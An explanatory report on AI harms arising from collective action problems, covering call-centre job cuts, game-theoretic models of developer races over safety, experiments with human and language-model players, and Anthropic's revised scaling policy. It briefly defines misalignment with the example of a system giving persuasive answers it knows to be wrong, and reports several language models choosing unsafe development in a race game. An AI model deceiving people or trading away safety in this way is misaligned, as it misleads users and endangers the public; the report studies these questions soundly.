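# Harms from AI that nobody intends: collective action problems among firms, regulators and users

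## What a collective action harm is, and how it differs from misuse, mistakes and rogue systems

Some of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do comes about when the companies that build AI models, the firms that use them, the public and the officials who oversee the industry each make a reasonable choice, given what everyone else is doing, but together produce a result that none of them wanted. This can happen without a wrongdoer or an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Overfishing is the textbook example. A boat that holds back mostly leaves more fish for the other boats, so no boat holds back, and eventually few fish are left. AI researchers usually call the idea "structural risk", although they use that term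 to mean rather different things.

In July 2026, for example, the ride-hailing company Uber cut nearly 10 percent of its customer service workforce. IANS's *Uber trims 10 pc of customer service staff amid AI efficiency push* (2026) reports that this was the first time Uber had tied job cuts directly to AI, though an internal message also described the organisation's fragmentation and hard-to-use newer tools as problems. Moneycontrol Hindi's *कॉल सेंटर वर्कर्स की जगह ले रहा AI* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft and other large companies were turning to AI for call-centre work at the same time, and names India and the Philippines as the countries likely to be most affected.

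A town that depends on call centres can lose the wages that keep its shops open even though nobody involved wants that to happen. A manager at one company wants to spend less on each complaint. A manager at a rival wants the same and knows that customers compare prices. The customer wants a refund today, and the supplier of the AI model sells to whoever pays. A company that kept all its own staff could not save the town if the others cut theirs.

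So far this is more a possibility than a description of what firms are doing. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 service and support leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21 percent said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI, and those cuts averaged 16.7 percent of the workforce over 18 months. Hiring freezes were more common, at 45 percent.

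### Sorting risks by where they come from

Writers on AI risk long divided harms into misuse, where people use AI for bad ends such as faking a politician's voice, and accidents, where systems behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the incentives of the people around it and how those incentives shape the technology in turn.

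People who worry about misuse imagine preventing harm by changing a malicious person's motives or removing their access to the tool, while people who worry about accidents imagine a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their examples already included job loss, because AI may make it more attractive to replace labour with capital. Later in 2019, *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* drew nearly the same distinction using the word "systemic", and counted the race between companies and between countries as a systemic risk in itself.

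A four-part division of AI harms now in use comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user directs the system to do harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile user | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
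| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | The system itself | The system gives persuasive answers that it knows to be wrong |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing that it will | A complicated world | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | Economic and political decisions pass bit by bit to AI systems |

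Misalignment includes what newspapers call rogue AI. A system causes harm "knowingly", in the broad sense used here, if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it.

Shah and colleagues class a harm as a structural risk if it arises from the dynamics among several parties and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. They warn that their four categories overlap and do not cover everything. They leave structural risks out of their plan because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call, uses the same four categories and describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far.

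Older schemes for classifying AI risks leave little room for a harm that several parties cause together. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and codes them by the entity that causes the harm (human or AI), by intent and by timing. It codes 35 percent of the risks as intentional, 35 percent as unintentional and the rest as unclear. But it counts a risk as intentional when it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing some goal. Managers who foresee that their job cuts, added to everyone else's, will leave a town without work would therefore be coded the same way as a swindler, as human and intentional, although they do not want that outcome. The repository's second classification, by type of harm, suits collective action harms better because it has categories for competitive dynamics, failures of governance and risks from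 the interaction of many agents. Only 7 percent of the frameworks mention that last category.

### The test on three cases

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recall a well-known account of how the First World War began, in which European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This pushed even defensive governments towards war. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. A calmer general in one capital would not have changed the timetable that the other capitals faced, so the case passes the test if this account is right. Historians still argue about the role of the railways, and if one emperor could have kept the peace by refusing to mobilise, the case fails.

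In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the unit. The crash does illustrate structural causes, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue, but it fails DeepMind's test because leaving that one brake on would have saved the pedestrian. Some company under the same pressures might sooner or later have had a similar crash anyway. That broader claim might pass the test, but it would need evidence from more than one company.

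The cuts in customer support are a borderline case. Had Uber kept its staff, other companies could still have cut theirs, so the overall decline in call-centre work meets the condition that changing one party's behaviour would not have prevented the harm. An individual Uber worker's job loss does not meet it, since Uber could have kept that worker. The harm must also come from dynamics among the parties. If Uber cut staff partly because its rivals were doing so, there was some interaction. If each company would have made the same cuts without rivals, the harm is only the large total of many separate decisions.

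### The dispute over "structural risk"

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a structural perspective on risk, which later writers often treated as a category of risk. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, thought this caused confusion. One can look at any risk from a structural perspective, including an accident like Uber's, so asking what share of AI risk is structural makes no sense unless one says which concept one means. They did find two narrower groups useful, both of which overlap with accidents and misuse. One is AI risks with structural causes, such as developers sacrificing safety for performance. The other is dangers that do not look like AI risks at all but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war becoming more likely because AI helps states find each other's hidden launch sites.

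The AI researcher David Krueger recommended their post as a primer. Yet in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) also put the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) in the structural class, "like climate change", a proportion that depends on how the class is defined.

Part of the disagreement is about blame. In the discussion under the post, Rohin Shah observed that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but he worried that without the structural language, people would see more careful developers as the solution and overlook the incentives that push developers to take less care.

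Shah was later first author of the DeepMind paper, which contains two definitions. Its opening pages give the test described above. A later chapter defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes stretch over so long a time that people could in principle counteract them. Its examples include AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, and the loss of a sense of achievement as AI does more of our work. These harms may be serious, but the companion example meets only the later definition, because a person absorbed in the app could stop using it and the harm need not involve dealings among several parties.

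Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defines structural risks much more broadly, as the dynamics that arise as advanced AI enters society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. Kilian argues that most AI risks have structural underpinnings and divides them into three categories: structural causes, AI systems as causes, and harmful feedback loops. The second category includes using AI to design a biological weapon, which nearly everyone else would classify as misuse. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also applies the term to chains of events and to risks that depend on one another. Slattery and colleagues found the same inconsistency across the whole field, with researchers using one word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

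A wide definition of structural risk is useful for mapping how a technology changes a society, but less useful for deciding whether the parties to a harm would gain from an agreement. This report therefore uses the term narrowly, to mean the risk of harm that arises from the interaction of several parties and that could not have been prevented by correcting one person or one system. A collective action problem is narrower still, because the parties must also have another set of choices available that would leave them all better off. DeepMind's test does not check for this last condition, but economics has the tools to do so.

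### Four problems in numbers

All the figures below are invented. They stand for money, or for anything else the parties care about.

An **externality** is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Suppose an employer saves 5 by replacing its telephone line with a chatbot. Callers who get no help from the chatbot turn to a public advice office, which has to spend 8 on them.

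| Employer's choice | Employer | Advice office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the telephone line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to the chatbot | 5 | −8 | −3 |

The employer switches, and the two together are 3 worse off. This is waste, but only one party made a decision, and that party gained. The advice office could in principle pay the employer 6 to keep the line, and both would be better off. With thousands of employers and offices, such bargains are hard to arrange.

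A **public good** is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models would be one. Suppose four developers each decide whether to spend 10 on such a method, and each contribution gives every one of the four a benefit of 4.

| Number of other developers who pay | Result if this developer pays | Result if it does not |
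|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |

In every row the developer does better by 6 if it does not pay. So none of them pays, and each gets 0 instead of the 6 it would get if all paid. In general, if a contribution costs *c* and brings *b* to each of *n* parties, nobody contributes alone when *b* is smaller than *c*, and the group is worse off as a result when *nb* is larger than *c*. Both conditions hold here, since *b* is 4, *c* is 10 and *nb* is 16.

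The **prisoner's dilemma** has the same logic with two players. Two developers each have a new model and can either test it for another three months or release it now. In each cell, the first number is for developer A and the second is for developer B.

| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by testing. Releasing is A's dominant strategy, the best choice whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both release and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had tested. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

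Now suppose that buyers avoid an untested model whenever a tested one is on sale, so that a developer who releases while the other tests gets 1 instead of 4. In this new game, a **coordination failure** can occur.

| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A releases** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

This table has two equilibria, one where both developers test and one where both release, because in each case neither gains by switching alone. They can stay in the second for years, although both would prefer that they both test. If A thinks that B will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 3*p* to A and releasing is worth 1, so A tests when *p* is above one third.

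In this second game, talk can be enough to get both parties to test. Suppose B announces that it will test. A has grounds to believe it, because if B meant to release, it would get 1 whatever A did and would gain nothing by lying. Once A believes B, A tests too, and B then does best by keeping its word. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the same announcement changes nothing. B wants A to test whatever B itself plans to do, so A learns little from the promise, and A does better to release even if the promise is sincere. The payoffs must include any shame or loss of trust from breaking a promise, and if these are large enough, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If it is one, something must change the payoffs to get both parties to test, such as a fine of 2 on every early release. A would then get 2 by releasing when B tests, less than the 3 from testing, and −1 by releasing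 when B releases, less than the 0 from testing.

Misidentifying the game can therefore lead to the wrong remedy. Meetings and joint statements will not change the behaviour of developers in a prisoner's dilemma, and penalties are heavier than necessary where a shared standard would be enough. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that maps AI risks onto two-player games, notes that capable and well-meaning agents can still produce disastrous results together, and criticises earlier work for concentrating on conflict and overlooking miscoordination. It adds that human societies spent centuries building treaties, contracts and regulators to handle such situations, while AI systems mostly act without them. In practice, the payoffs are hard to establish, because two developers may disagree about whether the same outcome is worth 4 or 1, and each may have reason to misstate its value.

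### Why a lost job does not settle the matter

Many actions affect other people only by changing prices or wages. Economists call these effects **pecuniary externalities**. Suppose that several employers adopt AI for customer support, and the wage of 1,000 support workers at other firms falls from $10 an hour to $9. Together, these workers lose $1,000 for every hour they all work. Their employers save the same amount and may pass some of it on to customers. This moves money from one group to another, whereas in the advice office example a loss of 8 produced a gain of only 5.

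In standard theory, such effects on prices and wages need not make an economy inefficient. If markets are competitive and people can insure and borrow against whatever may happen, the gains and losses cancel and no rearrangement would leave everyone better off. Those conditions are hard to meet, since hardly anyone can buy insurance against the decline of an occupation, and a worker who cannot borrow may be unable to retrain. Economists have known since the 1980s that when insurance and borrowing are limited, these effects can cause a net loss as well as redistribute money. But anyone who claims a net loss has to show it for the market in question.

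Losing a job still harms the person who loses it. Suppose a support worker earning $30,000 a year is laid off and eventually finds work at $24,000. The worker loses $6,000 a year, plus the months without pay, and may have to move to another town. If the employer and its customers save $15,000 a year after paying for the AI, they could compensate the worker in full and still be ahead. Usually they do not, and people may reasonably think that unfair and want the state to step in. But this is a dispute about who should get the gains, and the employers have no shared interest in having acted differently. The layoffs create a collective action problem among employers only if each employer's cuts also cost the others money, for example because laid-off workers spend less and every employer loses sales. Models of over-automation start from this loss of sales.

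Some job cuts are mistakes. In the Gartner survey, 7 percent of leaders said their organisations had already rehired people after earlier reductions, and another 11 percent planned to. The Gartner analyst Kathy Ross, whom Gibson quotes, attributes the reversals to companies that cut jobs because of what they expected from AI, before it had delivered. A company that does this hurts itself, and could have avoided the harm whatever its rivals did. But if it cut early because its rivals had, competition contributed to the mistake, and we can't tell the two cases apart by counting layoffs.

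## Why competing developers may take risks that none of them wants

The two games between developers A and B used invented payoffs. Real developers' choices depend on how much they gain by being first, how much time they save by cutting safety work, and who suffers if something goes wrong.

Suppose a developer moves ten engineers from testing its next model to training it, and the model comes out a month earlier. If customers tend to stay with the company they sign up with first, that month is worth a great deal. The chance of a serious accident goes up slightly. An accident would hurt the developer, but it would also hurt rivals (through emergency regulation, say) and the public, and the developer has no commercial reason to count their losses. The move is therefore profitable. Its rivals have now lost a month relative to the developer, which gives them a reason to move engineers too. Once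 they all do, the models come out in roughly the same order as before, but each is less safe.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a race to the bottom on safety. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from selling first, do not race in the same way. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market make established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. These pressures are weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily tell how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. The argument depends on an advantage to being first, which they concede may be small or absent, because a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer rules.

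### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

Most later models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

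A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now likelier by *ε*, so it expects to lose *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

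With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50 percent risk of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80 percent risk. No team wants these risks. Two teams can each expect a payoff of 0.25, but if both had chosen complete safety, each would have won half the time and could have expected 0.5. If enmity, *e*, falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, although five teams still run a 60 percent risk.

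Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities increases the risk. Suppose capability matters more than before, with *µ* = 2, and two teams have an enmity of 1. Their formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing, a 33 percent risk if each knows its own capability, and a 42 percent risk if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak gains most from taking chances, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

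Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. If capability matters enough, this effect outweighs the extra competition. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

All of this assumes that each team chooses only once. A team cannot respond after seeing a rival cut corners, or slow down to see whether the others do the same.

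### When a developer has reason to cooperate

Askell and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask what would make it rational for a developer to take care. Let *p* be the probability, as one developer sees it, that its rival will develop responsibly. Let *a* be its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if neither is careful. It should then be careful if

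*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five things favour cooperation, and they can be read off the formula:

| Condition | Change in the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Developers let others check their safety work |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for safe systems |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | A careful developer loses few customers to a careless one |
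| Low advantage | *c* falls | A fine takes away the profit from an early release |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | An accident at either company damages both |

Trust alone doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma such as the first game between A and B, but it can be enough in their second game, where buyers avoid an untested model if they can get a tested one. Game theorists call this second kind of game a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Askell and colleagues point out that anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but not the reverse. They add that a prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a Stag Hunt if the same players repeat it, because each can reward or punish the other in later rounds.

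They treat cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, which they admit is too simple. They also do not work out how a race unfolds over time, which two economists have since done.

### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two developers that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each developer chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

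There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk rises or stays the same as capability gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Until then, a developer's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more when they advance together.

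The two most important patterns are **racing**, in which both developers go at speed 1 forever and get further and further ahead of the threshold, and **pacing**, in which both move along the threshold at speed *g*, so that safety always keeps up.

#### Which pattern pays better for both

Suppose the developers start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*) without risk. Pacing is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) per dollar of current yearly profit, where *r* is the discount rate. If they race, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but may end at any time. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger in an "effective hazard", *h*, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk. Racing is then worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *h*) per dollar of current yearly profit.

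Pacing is at least as good for both when

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 0.04, with time in years, racing makes profits grow by 4 percent a year and pacing by 2 percent. The threshold is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so racing adds two percentage points of growth and is worth it only if the chance of disaster is below about 2 percent a year. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real companies.

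This comparison shows which pattern two developers would choose if they could sign a binding contract, but not what each will do when it chooses for itself.

#### What each developer does on its own

For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each developer's speed depends only on the current positions of the two developers and the threshold. They find a lower cutoff of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the same number as the line above, and an upper cutoff of (1 − *g*)*α*.

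The lower cutoff coincides with the joint comparison because, by racing, a developer can guarantee itself at least the payoff from joint racing, whatever the other does. A developer that races is always at the frontier, so it faces the same risk as if both were racing, and its rival can never be further ahead than a racing rival would be. If joint racing has a higher payoff than joint pacing, either developer will therefore break away.

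The upper cutoff contains *α* instead of *α* − *β* because slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. When both slow, each loses some growth from its own capability but gets part of it back because its rival is weaker too. A developer that slows alone gets nothing back. Let *α* be 0.10 and *β* be 0.06, which keeps the difference at 0.04. Slowing together then costs each developer two points of growth a year, and slowing alone costs five. With a discount rate of 0.10, the three regions look like this, with values in multiples of current yearly profit:

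| Effective hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.06 | 12.5 | 8.3 | Pacing only |

Below 0.02, both developers race and are better off for it, so there is no collective action problem between them. There may still be one between the developers and the public, because the model counts only lost profits, and shareholders could accept a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe that everyone else would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about losses to society.

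Between 0.02 and 0.05, both patterns are equilibria. Both developers prefer pacing, but they can get stuck racing because neither can make both of them pace just by slowing down itself. In one of the paper's examples, which uses different numbers, a developer with a slight lead considers pacing until its rival catches up. If the rival will race no matter what, pacing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing at once is worth 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it makes the leader race. If the rival would also pace after catching up, the leader would slow down.

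Above 0.05, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

So racing is not always a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers in the lowest range have nothing to regret, and two in the middle range have a coordination problem, in which each would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. Because developers interact repeatedly, threats of future racing can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can also rest on such a threat, with both developers racing forever after any breach. In either case, if each developer can see the other and respond, expectations may matter as much as penalties.

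Faster progress on safety, a higher risk and more patient developers all favour pacing. Yet the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as capability possibly can. Developers that have already gone far beyond the threshold may also keep racing where they would have paced from a better starting point, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much profit and leave them exposed to danger in the meantime.

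Both developers in the model know the hazard and agree about it, but real developers may not. In the example, a developer that puts the yearly risk at 1 percent wants to race, while one that puts it at 3 percent wants to pace. Even complete trust between them would not remove that disagreement.

### What rivals can see

Pacing in the middle range depends on each developer noticing quickly if the other speeds up. But AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between when a developer builds a capability and when it deploys it and its rival finds out. During that time, a developer can race in secret and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival will race too once it finds out, but the lead remains.

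If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot hold, however short the lag, while above the upper cutoff it can hold at any lag. Between the cutoffs, there is a longest lag at which pacing can hold, provided the risk never rises above the upper cutoff however far capability advances. With the illustrative figures above, and a risk that is the same at any distance beyond the threshold, that lag is about 4.8 years when the hazard is 0.03 and about five months when it is 0.021, just above the lower cutoff. Pacing can withstand less secrecy as developers get closer to being indifferent between racing and pacing.

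Beyond the longest lag, the situation becomes very like a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would still rather that both pace, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Secrecy can thus turn a problem that developers might solve by reassuring one another into one that reassurance cannot solve. An outside evaluator who reports on internal models would shorten the lag. This version of the model leaves out accidents with a hidden AI model inside the company, because it assumes that a capability creates risk only after deployment.

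The result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that a race is more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals. In their model, each team chooses only once, and learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to take more risk. In a race that goes on for years, a developer can also use what it learns to check whether a rival is keeping its word, and the prospect of being caught discourages cheating.

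Even then, more transparency does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) presents an earlier model in which developers who stop cannot restart. If the risk is high enough relative to the profit from further progress, each developer wants to stop if and only if the other stops. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so."

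If developers can detect immediately when a rival stops, rational developers stop by a definite point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will see it and stop too. If detection is slow, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each developer's confidence that its rival is not a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is middling, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both possible, and faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better, because a developer that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep developing while it waits.

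### More than two developers

Both of these models have two developers, but more than two companies are developing frontier AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three AI companies during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan distinguishes two reasons for racing. Companies compete for commercial leadership, and each considers only the risk that its speed adds to its own stake, even though a catastrophe would destroy every company's stake.

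In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies cover this stretch in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the three together would spread it over 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 percent. The contest accounts for more of this difference than the shared danger does. Removing the contest before the shared danger closes over 90 percent of the gap in the probability of catastrophe, but the contest's share is 65 percent when averaged over both orders of removal. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, these figures are 69 and 44 percent.

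The 18 months is an assumption, not a forecast. Gan took both that figure and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes about possible paths to advanced AI, and then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the companies in the model would race at that pace. Given these assumptions, Gan finds that companies would not go so fast merely because others share the harm from a catastrophe. They must also have a lot to win by beating one another. If the whole stretch takes less than about 13 months, no level of reward for speed reproduces the assumed pace in the model.

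Gan also finds that companies race harder when there are more of them, and that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all. When one adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way. This is less hopeful than the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader's slowdown can lead its rival to slow down too. But Gan's companies each choose one research share for the whole period, so none can slow down on condition that the others do.

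### People and language models in the same race

All these results assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and had them play a simplified technological race for money, in pairs, with each player acting for a company. They analysed the choices of 338 people.

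In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 point each that round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

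The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds therefore had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose safe development tie and get 59 points each. If both always choose unsafe development, each gets 68 points before any setback, or an expected 61 in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. So there is no collective action problem in the 10 percent group, where two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. There is one in the other two groups, and the temptation to choose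 unsafe development is strong. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the race by half a step and raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99, even in the 90 percent group.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. But after the first round, players chose unsafe development 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group and 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose it more often, at 64.0 percent. People's willingness to gamble, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict how often they took risks in the race.

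The more interesting findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This pattern was strong in every version of the analysis. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). In simpler versions that did not separate players by their last moves, the players in front took, if anything, more risks.

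Even the strong pattern may not be simple cause and effect, since each move depends on everything both players have done before. It is consistent with the idea that people take more risks when their rivals do. But we can't tell from the experiment whether competition makes people less careful, because everyone had a rival and the researchers never varied the amount of competition. The experiment also lacked the central feature of the theoretical models, a disaster that one developer causes and all suffer, because a setback hurt only the player who had it.

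In August 2026 the same two researchers and several colleagues repeated the game with language models as players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds:

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
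| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but this does not make it a good substitute for a person. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the humans, while nearly all of the two Claude models' games followed just two. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was little help in predicting GPT-5-nano's moves.

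The researchers told models that they represented an executive, described as anywhere from cautious to daring. Depending on the model, the share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most daring description than with the most cautious. People's measured appetite for risk, by contrast, made almost no difference to their choices. A language model's choices in such a game may reflect the prompt more than any settled attitude to safety.

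Models may also not understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. That model was not among the seven, so the test does not show that they were equally confused, but it does show that a model can recite the rules and make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the race.

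Neither experiment can settle which game real developers are playing. Participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, had no investors, employees, regulators or reputation to think about, and could not talk to their rivals or sign an agreement. More importantly, the researchers fixed the payoffs, whereas disagreements about AI companies are mainly about what the payoffs are, such as what a month's lead is worth and how likely a catastrophe is. But the theories make different predictions about how developers will respond to good evidence that their rivals have slowed down, which outsiders could observe. Developers with a coordination problem will slow down too, while those in a prisoner's dilemma will use the opportunity to pull ahead.

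## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, except in extreme emergencies.

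Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore rewrote its rules because of what it expected rivals to do.

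### Promises that depend on rivals

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay development if necessary in two situations, both involving a model that could automate its AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress:

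- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead in the meantime.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their safety.

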